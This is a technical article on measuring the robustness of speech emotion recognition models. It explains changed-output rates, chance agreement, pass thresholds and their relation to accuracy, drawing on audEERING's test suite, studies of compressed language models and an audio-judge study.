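Two outputs can also agree by luck. A model that ignored its input and picked one of four emotions at random would leave about a quarter of its labels unchanged. Most models favour some labels over others, which raises this floor. If p_c is the share of original recordings that get label c, and q_c the share of altered recordings that get it, the agreement expected by chance is

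p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_Cq_C.

Derington and colleagues give enough detail to work this out for one of their models, hubert-L, on podcast speech with white noise at an SNR of 20 dB. The figures are approximate because the paper rounds the largest counts.

| Label | Share, clean | Share, with noise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 12% | 9% | 1% |
| happiness | 34% | 28% | 9% |
| neutral | 42% | 48% | 20% |
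| sadness | 11% | 16% | 2% |

The products add up to about a third. The model actually left about 86% of its labels unchanged, far more than chance would produce. A common way to combine the two numbers is Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Kappa here is about 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer, because chance agreement is then 100%.

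For numerical scores, the floor depends on how widely the scores spread. audEERING includes a reference model in the suite that draws its scores at random from a normal distribution between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/6. The difference between two independent scores with standard deviation s has a standard deviation of s√2. Two scores therefore fall within a tolerance t of each other with probability

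2Φ(t / (s√2)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the suite's tolerance of 0.05, this gives the following.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Unchanged by chance |
|---|---|
| 1/6 (about 0.167) | 17% |
| 0.10 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.025 | 84% |

A model whose scores vary little will look stable even if those scores have nothing to do with the speech. An unchanged rate of 85% is strong evidence of robustness when the scores have a standard deviation of 1/6, but almost none when it is 0.025. Testers should therefore publish the standard deviation of the scores next to the rate, or scale the tolerance to it.

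### Pass thresholds

The suite's 95% threshold applies only to the small changes. The threshold is 90% for background noise; 80% for spectral tilt, other microphones, and simulated positions and rooms; and 50% for the low-quality phone line.

The thresholds fall as the alterations get harsher, so a pass means something different in each group. A model can pass the phone test even if almost half of its outputs change. Random scores with a standard deviation of 0.05 would also pass, because 52% of them would count as unchanged. For labelled data, the suite also requires the CCC to fall by less than 0.05, but random scores would probably meet this condition too, because their CCC is already close to zero. The suite's correctness tests would catch a model that produced random scores.

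Derington and colleagues offer these numbers as examples and advise users to adapt them to the application. They think users with no particular requirement should look at the individual results and leave out the thresholds. Users can often work out a threshold from the application. Suppose a call centre handles 2,000 calls a day and its staff have time to recheck 40 that the software may have mislabelled because of a poor connection. The staff can then cope with changed outputs on at most 2% of calls, so the threshold for the phone test should be 98% rather than 50%.

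Derington and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for sample size in their fairness tests, which compare groups of speakers. They simulated a model with random outputs 1,000 times, recorded the largest difference between groups that arose by chance, and used it as a guide to the threshold. With 60 recordings per accent, the average score for an accent may differ from the overall average by up to 0.075. In the language test, with 2,000 recordings per language, the limit is 0.03. The robustness thresholds, however, are the same regardless of dataset size.

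With small datasets, a fixed threshold produces many wrong verdicts for models whose true rate is close to it. Suppose the threshold is 95% unchanged outputs and the test uses 300 independent recordings. A model with a true changed-output rate of 4% would fail about one time in five, and a model with a true rate of 6% would pass about as often. A tester can avoid most of these errors by allowing three verdicts. The model passes if the whole confidence interval for the unchanged rate is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the tester needs more recordings.

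### Counting passed tests

The share of passed tests makes eleven models easy to compare, but it leaves out how far each result was from its threshold. Two hypothetical models illustrate this on the ten small changes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rate, white noise | 94% | 40% |
| Unchanged rate, each of the other nine | 94% | 96% |
| Average unchanged rate | 94% | 90.4% |
| Tests passed | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

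Most users would prefer model A, which narrowly misses every threshold and scores zero, to model B, which scores 90% but fails badly when there is faint hiss.

The overall robustness score also depends on how the tests are weighted. It gives each group of tests equal weight, and only two of the arousal tests use other microphones, so one microphone result counts as much as ten results for small changes. That may be justified, since microphones often change, but the weighting follows from how many tests happen to be in each group. The score also mixes two kinds of measurement, because half of the background noise tests measure the loss of CCC or recall rather than the share of changed outputs.

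Small differences in the score therefore mean little. Wavlm and w2v2-L-vox, ranked second and third for robustness, passed 67.0% and 66.4% of the tests, averaged over arousal, dominance, valence and the emotion categories. A different verdict on a single microphone test for arousal would move a model's average by about 2 percentage points, more than three times the gap between these two models. Derington and colleagues warn that a slight change in a measurement or a threshold can turn a pass into a failure. audEERING publishes the individual results online, where readers can see which verdicts were close.

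## What the rate shows that accuracy does not, and the reverse

Half of the speech emotion suite's background noise tests measure how much accuracy a model loses, and the other half count changed outputs. Both halves use the same recordings and noise, but a model can pass one and fail the other.

A tester with labelled recordings can compute three figures. Accuracy on a fixed set is the share of unaltered recordings for which the model gives the right answer. Accuracy on an altered set is the share it gets right after the tester changes the audio, for example by adding noise or lowering the volume. The changed-output rate is the share of recordings for which the model's output differs between the two sets, so the tester can compute it without the labels.

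### How changes cancel out

If the transformation leaves the right answer as it was, an output can go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. Let a, b and c, in that order, be the shares of all recordings that change in these ways. Then

changed-output rate = a + b + c

change in accuracy = b − a.

Changes between two wrong answers never affect accuracy, and the other changes pull it in opposite directions.

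Suppose an emotion classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 recordings, and a tester adds café noise to all of them.

| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise, same label as before | Wrong with noise, new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without noise (800) | 740 | – | 60 |
| Wrong without noise (200) | 55 | 110 | 35 |

The classifier is now right on 740 + 55 = 795 recordings, so its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 79.5%. But its label changed on 60 + 55 + 35 = 150 recordings, so its changed-output rate is 15%.

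A tester who looked only at accuracy would probably conclude that café noise is harmless. She couldn't be sure that accuracy had fallen, because 60 outputs changed from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right, which is close to an even split. At the same proportions, she would need about 18,000 recordings to distinguish the fall from chance. The changed-output rate has a 95% interval of 12.9% to 17.3%, so 1,000 recordings are enough to show that the labels are unstable.

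If a company's staff ring back every caller whom the software labels as angry, noise in the room can affect who gets a call by changing the labels. A company that only tracks the monthly share of angry calls can tolerate these changes, provided that as many calls gain the angry label as lose it.

The changed-output rate can be just as misleading when reported without accuracy. All three rows in the next table have 800 right answers before the inputs are altered, and all three have the same rate.

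| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Changed-output rate | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 35 | 15% | 79.5% |
| 140 | 5 | 5 | 15% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 130 | 10 | 15% | 92.0% |

The middle row describes a serious failure. The last row could describe a filter that removes hum from the recordings, which most users would welcome, but that row still shows that hum had been affecting the classifier's answers.

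### The limits each measure sets on the other

Let e₁ be the error rate on the original recordings, e₂ the error rate on the altered ones, and s the share of recordings that get the same wrong label both times. Then

e₁ = b + c + s and e₂ = a + c + s.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives e₂ − e₁ = a − b. The sum a + b + c can't be smaller than the difference between a and b, so the changed-output rate is at least the difference between the error rates. Adding the equations gives e₁ + e₂ = a + b + 2c + 2s, which can't be smaller than a + b + c. So

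|e₂ − e₁| ≤ changed-output rate ≤ e₁ + e₂.

In the café example, the error rate was 20% without noise and 20.5% with it, so the changed-output rate could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 40.5%. It would have been 0.5% if the noise had turned five right answers wrong and changed nothing else, and 40.5% if the noise had corrected all 200 errors and caused 205 new ones.

Accuracy limits the changed-output rate much more tightly for a model that rarely errs. With 98% accuracy on both the original and altered inputs, the rate can't exceed 4%. The limits are loosest for tasks that are hard for models, such as speech emotion recognition. Derington and colleagues ask only that average recall (the share of each emotion's recordings that the model labels correctly, averaged over the emotions) exceed 50%. A classifier that is wrong on half of the recordings, with and without noise, could have any changed-output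 rate from 0% to 100%.

A tester without labels can use the upper limit to calculate a minimum average error rate, as she did with the quieter recordings. In the café example, 15% of the outputs changed, so the two error rates average at least 7.5%. The true average is just over 20%, so this minimum is not very informative.

When there are only two possible labels, every changed output goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Readers can then calculate how many went each way from the published figures. The share of all outputs that went from right to wrong is a = (rate + e₂ − e₁)/2, where "rate" is the changed-output rate and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates before and after the inputs are altered. If the error rate rises from 20% to 22% and the changed-output rate is 10%, then 6% of outputs went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

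These limits hold if the alteration preserved every right answer. If it changed the right answer for a share v of the recordings, each limit loosens by v.

A similar rule applies to numerical scores. If y is the true value, the distance between the two scores is at least the difference between their distances from y and at most the sum. Averaged over all recordings, the size of the shift therefore lies between the difference and the sum of the two mean absolute errors. The suite's own measures, the change in CCC and the unchanged rate, are much more loosely related.

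### A spectral tilt that raised the CCC

audEERING's *Robustness spectral tilt* shows how far apart the two measures can be. One of the models is CNN14, here predicting dominance, which is how much in control a speaker sounds. A downward tilt boosts the low frequencies and an upward tilt the high ones. To pass, a model must lose less than 0.05 of its CCC and leave more than 80% of its scores unchanged. MSP-Podcast is the suite's set of podcast recordings.

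| Dataset | Tilt | Change in CCC | Unchanged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | downward | −0.03 (pass) | 63% (fail) |
| MSP-Podcast | upward | −0.12 (fail) | 42% (fail) |
| IEMOCAP | downward | −0.09 (fail) | 47% (fail) |
| IEMOCAP | upward | +0.12 (pass) | 41% (fail) |

The downward tilt moved more than a third of the podcast scores by at least 0.05 but lowered CCC by only 0.03. On IEMOCAP, the upward tilt moved well over half the scores and brought them closer to the true values.

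The formula for the CCC shows how this can happen. If ρ is the correlation between the scores and the true values, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ their averages, then

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²).

The last term lowers the CCC when the scores are too high or too low on average. If both standard deviations are 0.15, the correlation is 0.7, and the scores are on average 0.10 too low, the CCC is 0.57. If a tilt then raises every score by 0.10, the averages match and the CCC rises to 0.70, although every score counts as changed. CNN14's result on IEMOCAP may have a similar cause. audEERING plots the scores with and without the tilt, so readers can check for such a shift.

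The higher CCC hardly counts in CNN14's favour, because the same upward tilt lowered its CCC by 0.12 on the podcasts. A developer can't rely on a distortion that happens to correct a model's bias on one dataset. The average change in CCC over the two datasets is 0.00, so someone who read only that average would think the tilt was harmless.

The same page covers three other models. Two, w2v2-b and hubert-b, lost at most 0.02 CCC under any tilt, but the upward tilt still changed about a quarter of their scores on IEMOCAP. The third, axlstm, gained 0.02 CCC under the upward tilt on IEMOCAP, while half of its scores changed.

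The four models, two tilts and two datasets make 16 comparisons. The model passes on both measures in seven and fails on both in three. In the other six, it passes on CCC but fails on unchanged scores. With these thresholds, counting unchanged scores is the stricter test. It might not be stricter elsewhere, because a few very large errors can greatly reduce a model's accuracy but barely affect the count.

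### When the model changes instead of the input

The same arithmetic applies when developers alter the model instead of the inputs. They often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. They usually check the result by comparing accuracy on standard benchmarks. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) also compared the individual answers.

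One of the models tested, Yi-6b chat, answered 62.95% of questions correctly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question. An 8-bit version had exactly the same accuracy, but 5.20% of its answers differed from the original model's. About 1.8% of answers went from right to wrong, and the same share went from wrong to right. The remaining 1.6% went from one wrong option to another.

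Dutta and colleagues use the word *flips* only for changes between right and wrong, so their main figure for this model is 3.62%. They leave out changes between wrong answers partly because users may care less about them, and partly because free-text wrong answers rarely match word for word, so counting them would inflate the figure. By this definition, the café example has a flip rate of 11.5%, compared with a changed-output rate of 15%.

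| Model and compression | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat, 8-bit (GPTQ) | MMLU | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| Yi-6b chat, 8-bit (Bitsandbytes) | MMLU | 0.00 | 3.62% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, 4-bit (Bitsandbytes) | PIQA | 0.00 | 6.09% |
| Cohere's Command R+, 8-bit (Bitsandbytes) | GSM8K | 0.00 | 12.43% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, 8-bit (SmoothQuant) | MMLU | −2.36 | 13.62% |

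PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. The names in brackets are compression methods. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the first four rows, but their number of flips differs by a factor of almost 50. Some of the flips on GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps of a calculation, may be ordinary variation between runs. But only 1.38% of grades changed in Rane's repeat runs of another model, and variation of that size would explain only a small part of the 12.43% flip rate.

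The changes cancel surprisingly well. Yi-6b had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer can change to one right option or to either of two other wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. Yi-6b's average margin was 0.72 when its answer was right and 0.36 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance tends to change wrong answers more easily. Compression changed 2.8% of Yi-6b's right answers and 9.1% of its wrong ones.

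These figures nearly reproduce the balance. Right answers make up 63% of the total, and 2.8% of them changed, so about 1.8% of all answers went from right to wrong. Wrong answers make up the other 37%, and 9.1% of them changed, which is about 3.4% of all answers. Roughly half of those changed to the right option, so about 1.7% of all answers went from wrong to right. That half is more than the one in three expected by chance, probably because the right option was often the model's second choice.

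The explanation should also apply to altered inputs whenever the alteration acts like a small random change, but it doesn't guarantee that changes in the two directions will balance. In the last row of the table, about 8.0% of answers went from right to wrong and only 5.6% went from wrong to right.

Dutta and colleagues also tested whether flips matter to users when accuracy holds up, using MT-Bench, 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama 2 70B chat scored 7.43 uncompressed and 7.06 with the 8-bit Bitsandbytes method, although its MMLU accuracy had fallen by only about half a point. Some smaller models scored higher after compression, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. The same noise could account for part of the larger model's drop, so this is moderate evidence that flips matter to users. The researchers describe flips as a warning that behaviour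 has changed, and the change may or may not make answers worse.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) extended the comparison to 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Felicio measured how often the model's top choice for the next token changed and the average amount of probability that moved between tokens. The two were nearly equal, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. For small disturbances of this kind, the changed-output rate is a good measure of how far a model's predictions have moved, but Felicio warns that it does not measure whether they have become better or worse.

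### What a low rate can hide

A classifier that answers "neutral" to every recording passes every invariance test, because its output stays the same however the recordings are altered. But if 40% of the recordings are neutral, it is wrong on the other 60%.

Few developers would release such a model, but milder versions are plausible. A classifier that outputs "neutral" whenever its confidence is low will look more stable than one that picks a definite label. An emotion model that uses a speaker's words but not her voice may pass every test that leaves the words audible. A developer who selects or trains models only for a high unchanged rate may end up with one of these.

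A useful model can also make the same mistake every time. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) separates arbitrariness from inaccuracy for models retrained on different samples of data, whose predictions for a person can all agree and all be wrong. In the café example, the classifier mislabeled 260 recordings at least once. The invariance test flags 150 of them and misses the 110 that got the same wrong label twice.

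CheckList's minimum functionality tests found errors of this kind in the commercial sentiment services of 2019. Ribeiro and colleagues gave them negative sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Google's and Amazon's services misclassified all of them, and Microsoft's misclassified 98.4%. If the researchers had replaced "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" and counted changed outputs, they could easily have found none.

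The remaining objection is that a model can give the same output when the right answer has changed. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish this excessive invariance from excessive sensitivity, the failure that invariance tests look for, in which the output changes although the right answer has not.

To find examples of the second failure, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. For each photograph, it produces 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same scores as the first. A search produced nearly the same result for ResNet-152, an ordinary network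 that can't run backwards.

A highly accurate classifier can still keep its answer when the correct answer changes. In one task, a classifier had to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lay on. It reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. These inputs are artificial, and a user is unlikely to meet one by accident, but they show that neither high accuracy nor a stable output proves that a model uses all the information that matters.

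Trying to make a model more robust can make this failure worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied models that read handwritten digits. One model had a mathematical proof that its answer would stay correct on 87% of the test images even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that changes within this limit never turn one digit into another.

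Tramèr and colleagues used a computer to alter 100 images of digits within the limit, aiming to make each look like a different digit, and asked people what they saw. The model's answer matched the original label for 96% of the images, but matched what people now saw for only 63%. One of the researchers then altered 50 images by hand, and on these the model agreed with people just 12% of the time. The model would still have scored very well on the usual count of changed outputs.

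When people read a computer-altered image as a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 51% of the time, while five networks designed for robustness agreed only 8% to 27% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks to withstand increasingly large changes, and agreement with people fell as the size of those changes increased. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports the same pattern.

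Invalid pairs are again the cause. Training on them teaches the model to ignore information it needs. For example, training an emotion model to give the same arousal score whatever the pitch would probably raise its unchanged rate on pitch-shifted speech, but it would also teach the model to ignore one of the best clues to arousal.

### Measures to report with the rate

The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy beside the changed-output rate. A classifier that always outputs "neutral" would then show a rate of 0% but an accuracy of 40%, so readers would not mistake its stability for quality. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a decision-making model can become before its decisions change, does this well. It reports the rate with a Wilson interval, the raw number of changes and the accuracy. It also reruns the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and input orders to find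 out how many decisions change even without compression.

If the inputs are labelled, the tester can also split the changes into right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to a different wrong answer. Changes from right to wrong matter most to most users. Engineers who replace an old model with a new one call these *negative flips*, and care about them because customers notice when something that worked stops working.

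Accuracy can change only when outputs change. In the café example, the tester can therefore split the changes into better and worse by labeling only the 150 of 1,000 recordings whose outputs changed. She would find 60 changes for the worse and 55 for the better, so she would know that accuracy had fallen by half a point, but not what it was before or after. These recordings are probably borderline for people too, so raters will probably disagree on them more than usual.

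Another useful figure is *correct-consistency*, the share of inputs for which two outputs agree and are right. *Wisdom of the Ensemble* (2020) defines it for comparing two models, but it works equally well for two versions of an input. In the café example it is 74%, lower than both the accuracy of 80% and the unchanged rate of 85%. The classifier that always outputs "neutral" scores 40%, so it gains nothing from never changing its answer. But correct-consistency requires a label for every recording whose output stayed the same, whereas the main advantage of an invariance test is that it needs no labels.

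None of these figures shows whether a model changes its output when it should. Measuring that requires alterations that change the right answer in a known way. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for models that classify whether two questions mean the same thing. In one test they changed a name in both questions, which shouldn't affect the answer. In another they changed it in only one, which should give the questions different meanings.

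| Test | Expected result | BERT failed | RoBERTa failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name changed in both questions | no change | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Name changed in one question | "different" | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| One question replaced by a paraphrase of the other | "same" | 69.0% | 25.0% |

Both models did worse when the test required a particular answer. A model that ignored names would pass the first test perfectly and do badly on the second.

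The tester has to include more than one kind of expected answer, because a model that always answered "different" would pass the first two tests and fail the third completely. A model that always gave the same answer would also pass CheckList's test with added insults.

For speech emotion, a tester could use RAVDESS, one of the suite's datasets, in which 24 actors say the same two sentences in several emotions, most of them at both normal and strong intensity. An arousal model should score strong anger higher than normal anger from the same actor, and a model that scores them equally is too insensitive. Listeners should confirm the difference in each pair, since an actor's attempt at stronger anger may not sound stronger.

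Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, combine the two kinds of test into one number. They developed it for software that judges whether a language model's written reasoning is the reasoning it actually used, but the idea is general. If U is the unchanged rate on alterations that preserve the right answer, and S is the share of correct responses to alterations that change it, the core of their score is the harmonic mean

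2US / (U + S).

A model with U = 85% and S = 60% has a combined score of about 70%. A model that never changes its output has U = 100% and S = 0%, so its combined score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. The combined score is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show which of the two values is low, so testers should publish both.

The table sets the measures side by side.

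| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original inputs | labels | errors on inputs like those in the test set | the effect of other conditions |
| Accuracy on altered inputs | labels and a label-preserving alteration | an overall loss or gain | changes that cancel out, and changes between wrong answers |
| Changed-output rate | a label-preserving alteration | changes in any direction | repeated errors, constant answers, and whether a change helps or harms |
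| Rate split by type of change | labels for the changed inputs | how many changes help and how many harm | repeated errors and constant answers |
| Correct-consistency | labels and a label-preserving alteration | the share of inputs that the model gets right both times | whether the rest are repeated errors or changes |
| Test that expects a change | an alteration with a known effect on the right answer | insensitivity, and constant answers if the expected answers vary | errors unrelated to the feature that was altered |

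## What these tests have found in speech and audio models

Derington and colleagues ran the speech emotion suite on eleven models. Nine are transformers, the type of network used in most language models. The other two are CNN14 and axlstm. CNN14 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over a spectrogram. The axlstm model is an xLSTM, which processes a recording step by step and keeps a running memory of it.

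All the models except CNN14 had *pre-training*, in which a network learns general patterns from a large amount of audio without emotion labels. The researchers then used roughly 100 hours of podcast speech to train the models to recognise emotion. For wavlm, they used a version already trained for this task on a later edition of the same podcast collection.

| Model | Speech in pre-training | CCC, arousal | Robustness tests passed, arousal | Robustness tests passed, all tasks |
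|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2v2-L-robust | 63,000 hours, English, some by telephone | 0.64 | 73% | 69% |
| wavlm | 94,000 hours, English | 0.61 | 70% | 67% |
| w2v2-L-vox | 100,000 hours, parliaments, 23 languages | 0.63 | 71% | 66% |
| hubert-L | 60,000 hours, English audiobooks | 0.63 | 64% | 65% |
| data2vec | 960 hours, English audiobooks | 0.62 | 50% | 58% |
| w2v2-L-xls-r | over 400,000 hours, 128 languages | 0.63 | 34% | 48% |
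| w2v2-L | 960 hours, English audiobooks | 0.63 | 41% | 46% |
| w2v2-b | 960 hours, English audiobooks | 0.60 | 51% | 45% |
| hubert-b | 960 hours, English audiobooks | 0.60 | 37% | 43% |
| CNN14 | none | 0.50 | 25% | 31% |
| axlstm | 3,000 hours within general audio | 0.50 | 20% | 26% |

The nine transformers are almost equally accurate on arousal (CCC between 0.60 and 0.64), but they pass between 34% and 73% of the robustness tests. The lowest and highest scores both come from a group of four models, w2v2-L and the three whose names begin with it. These four have the same architecture and size and learned emotion from the same podcasts, so the difference probably comes from pre-training. Some of it could be luck, because Derington and colleagues trained each of these models only once.

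It is less clear what made some pre-training data better. Derington and colleagues suggest that telephone speech helped w2v2-L-robust, but telephone calls make up less than 4% of its pre-training data, and w2v2-L-vox, which was pre-trained on recordings of parliaments, did nearly as well. The amount of speech seems to matter, since the top four models each had at least 60,000 hours. However, w2v2-L-xls-r had by far the most and came sixth. Derington and colleagues point out that its only telephone speech came from a corpus of African and Asian languages, and think this imbalance may have made it less robust. Confirming that would require pre-training the model again on different data.

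They also conclude that larger models are more robust than smaller ones with the same pre-training data, but the evidence is weak. The large w2v2-L does better than the small w2v2-b by less than one percentage point overall, and does worse on both arousal and dominance.

In all four tasks, every transformer passes more robustness tests than CNN14 and axlstm, though the margin for emotion categories is tiny, at 48.0% against 47.6%. The architecture may not be the reason, because CNN14 had no pre-training, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of axlstm's unchanged pre-trained network, whereas they adjusted most of each transformer.

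### Coughs, sneezes and hiss

Most of the models failed more than half of the background noise tests, and coughs, sneezes and white noise had the largest effect. Derington and colleagues tested hubert-L on about 8,200 podcast recordings, and the next table gives the changed-output rate for each label the model had assigned to the clean audio.

| Label on clean audio | One cough, 10 dB SNR | One sneeze, 10 dB SNR | White noise, 20 dB SNR |
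|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| happiness | 2% | 4% | 21% |
| neutral | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| sadness | 51% | 49% | 8% |
| all recordings | 27% | 26% | 14% |

Adding a single cough to a recording changed nearly twice as many emotion labels as adding white noise throughout. About 85% of the changes caused by the cough were to happiness, whose share of all labels rose from 34% to 56%. Derington and colleagues suspect that the models mistake coughs and sneezes for laughter. White noise shifted labels towards neutral and sadness. Both sounds would impair software that looks for angry callers, because the cough turned 24% of the anger labels into happiness and white noise turned 28% of them into neutral or sadness.

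Most of the changes caused by coughs are probably errors. In Jaiswal and Mower Provost's study, similar background sounds changed the emotion that most listeners heard in at most 5% of clips. That is far below 27%, although the coughs in the two studies may have differed in loudness.

The table also shows how much the overall rate depends on the test set. If hubert-L labelled 90% of a collection as happiness and 10% as neutral, a cough would change only about 6% of the labels at the table's rates. The model would then pass the suite's threshold of 90% unchanged labels, which it fails on the podcasts, where 73% of labels stay unchanged.

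In audEERING's *Robustness background noise*, one valence model's CCC falls by an average of only 0.02 to 0.03 under environmental noise, music, sneezing and white noise. CNN14's spectral tilt results showed that many scores can change even when the loss of accuracy is this small.

### Other microphones, rooms and phone lines

The microphone test uses 5,000 recordings of people speaking Singapore English into a headset while other devices also recorded them, including a mobile phone and a *boundary microphone*, which is made to lie on a flat surface such as a table. audEERING gives the share of arousal scores that differed by less than 0.05 between the headset recording and the one from another device.

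| Model | Headset to boundary microphone | Headset to mobile phone |
|---|---|---|
| CNN14 | 43% | 28% |
| axlstm | 51% | 44% |
| w2v2-b | 73% | 58% |
| hubert-b | 79% | 76% |

All four models failed both tests by falling short of the 80% threshold, so they all score zero for this group, even though hubert-b kept almost three times as many scores as CNN14 on the phone. One of the eight failures, hubert-b's 79%, is too close to the threshold to be certain. If the recordings were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 78% to 80%.

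The model that passes more robustness tests can be the wrong choice for a particular use. For arousal, w2v2-b passes 51% of all tests and hubert-b passes 37%, but hubert-b looks like the better choice if callers will use different devices.

CNN14's 28% is about what two unrelated sets of scores would produce if each had a standard deviation of 0.10. Its scores on the phone recordings could still be meaningful, because a uniform shift of 0.06 would change every score but keep the speakers in the same order. A tester would need emotion labels to find out whether the headset or the phone gave more accurate scores.

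The four models rank in a similar order when audEERING tilts the spectrum. For arousal, audEERING reports that CNN14 passed 25% of the tilt tests, axlstm 50%, and w2v2-b and hubert-b 75% each. CNN14 also came last and axlstm third for dominance and valence. For valence, hubert-b passed all eight tests and CNN14 only one. Because a tilt imitates a different microphone and these tests used other speech, CNN14's sensitivity to the recording device is unlikely to be specific to the Singapore recordings.

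With simulated recordings, researchers can test a change of room separately from a change of position within a room. The next table shows the average unchanged rate over three collections of clean speech, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets. Each row is for a different model, so the two figures in a row can be compared with each other but not with those in other rows.

| Task | Other positions, compared with 1 metre | Other rooms, compared with a recording booth |
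|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 87% (79% to 92%) | 63% (59% to 66%) |
| Dominance | 86% (80% to 92%) | 77% (70% to 84%) |
| Valence | 62% (58% to 68%) | 65% (62% to 68%) |

audEERING found that changing the room altered almost three times as many of the arousal model's scores as changing the speaker's position. The dominance model had the same weakness to a lesser degree. For a developer who has tested such a model only in a studio, kitchens and stairwells are therefore a bigger concern than where the speaker stands. The valence model was about equally unstable in both tests and failed on all six combinations of test and speech collection.

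For the simulated phone line, the paper gives only the average share of tests passed across all models, but audEERING publishes the individual results online. The overall scores can still be used to check whether telephone speech in pre-training explains the success of w2v2-L-robust. Its arousal score is 31 percentage points higher than that of w2v2-L, and the phone tests make up one sixth of the score, so they can account for at most 17 points of the gap. At least 14 points must come from other tests, such as those for noise and microphones, so whatever helped the model was not limited to phone lines.

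Derington and colleagues conclude that the models, including w2v2-L-robust, are not robust enough for uses that involve background noise or different microphones, and that w2v2-L-robust may need further training on altered audio before anyone relies on it. The microphone and noise results support that conclusion, at least for users who act on individual scores.

### Stable scores that follow the words

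A model may keep its output steady by relying on what people say instead of how they say it. Derington and colleagues tested for this using synthetic speech, with positive, neutral or negative words spoken in a neutral tone. They measured how far the words moved the average valence score. The table shows those shifts alongside the share of valence robustness tests each model passed.

| Model | Shift, negative words | Shift, positive words | Robustness tests passed, valence |
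|---|---|---|---|
| data2vec | −0.15 | +0.16 | 65% |
| wavlm | −0.12 | +0.13 | 63% |
| hubert-L | −0.12 | +0.12 | 55% |
| w2v2-L-robust | −0.12 | +0.13 | 53% |
| w2v2-L-vox | −0.02 | +0.02 | 47% |
| w2v2-L | 0.00 | 0.00 | 44% |
| w2v2-L-xls-r | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41% |
| hubert-b | −0.09 | +0.11 | 32% |
| w2v2-b | −0.03 | +0.05 | 30% |
| axlstm | −0.01 | +0.01 | 28% |
| CNN14 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 21% |

The four models that respond most to the words are also the four most robust for valence. One would expect this if the models relied on the words, because faint hiss or a different room leaves speech intelligible. They are also the most accurate on valence, with a CCC between 0.47 and 0.51, and Derington and colleagues conclude that they use the sentiment of the text to predict it.

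The link is suggestive but not proven, because eleven models is a small sample and hubert-b, which also follows the words, passes only 32% of the tests. A tester could check the link by repeating the noise tests on recordings in which everyone says the same neutral sentence, as in RAVDESS. If the four models lost their lead, that would indicate that their stability came from the words.

Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Words are good evidence of how people feel, but a company that buys a model to detect tone of voice would be misled by a high unchanged rate if the model achieved it by relying on the text.

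### An audio language model as a judge

*Audio language models* take speech as input and answer in words, so a user can give them almost any task. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to compare two recordings, for example to decide which of two spoken answers to a question was better. The model could also declare a tie.

Researchers added white noise to spoken versions of chatbot answers and counted how many verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio stayed the same. They limited the test to judgements about content, because noise might change the right answer to a question about sound quality. At the harshest setting, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 dB, the noise had 89% of the amplitude of the speech. GPT-4o-Audio kept 85% of its verdicts in the category they call "chosen", 93% in "not chosen" and 73% in "tie".

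Manakul and colleagues compare these figures with the 33% they would expect if the noise had completely destroyed the speech. That baseline assumes that a model given only noise would pick each of the three verdicts equally often, which may not be true. If it instead called a tie 80% of the time and chose each of the other verdicts 10% of the time, 80% of the ties would survive by chance, so the measured 73% would be no sign of robustness. The other two figures would then be stronger evidence of robustness than they appear, because only 10% of those verdicts would survive by chance.

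A tester could find the true baseline by running the judge on noise without speech and counting its verdicts. She should also run the clean recordings twice as a control.

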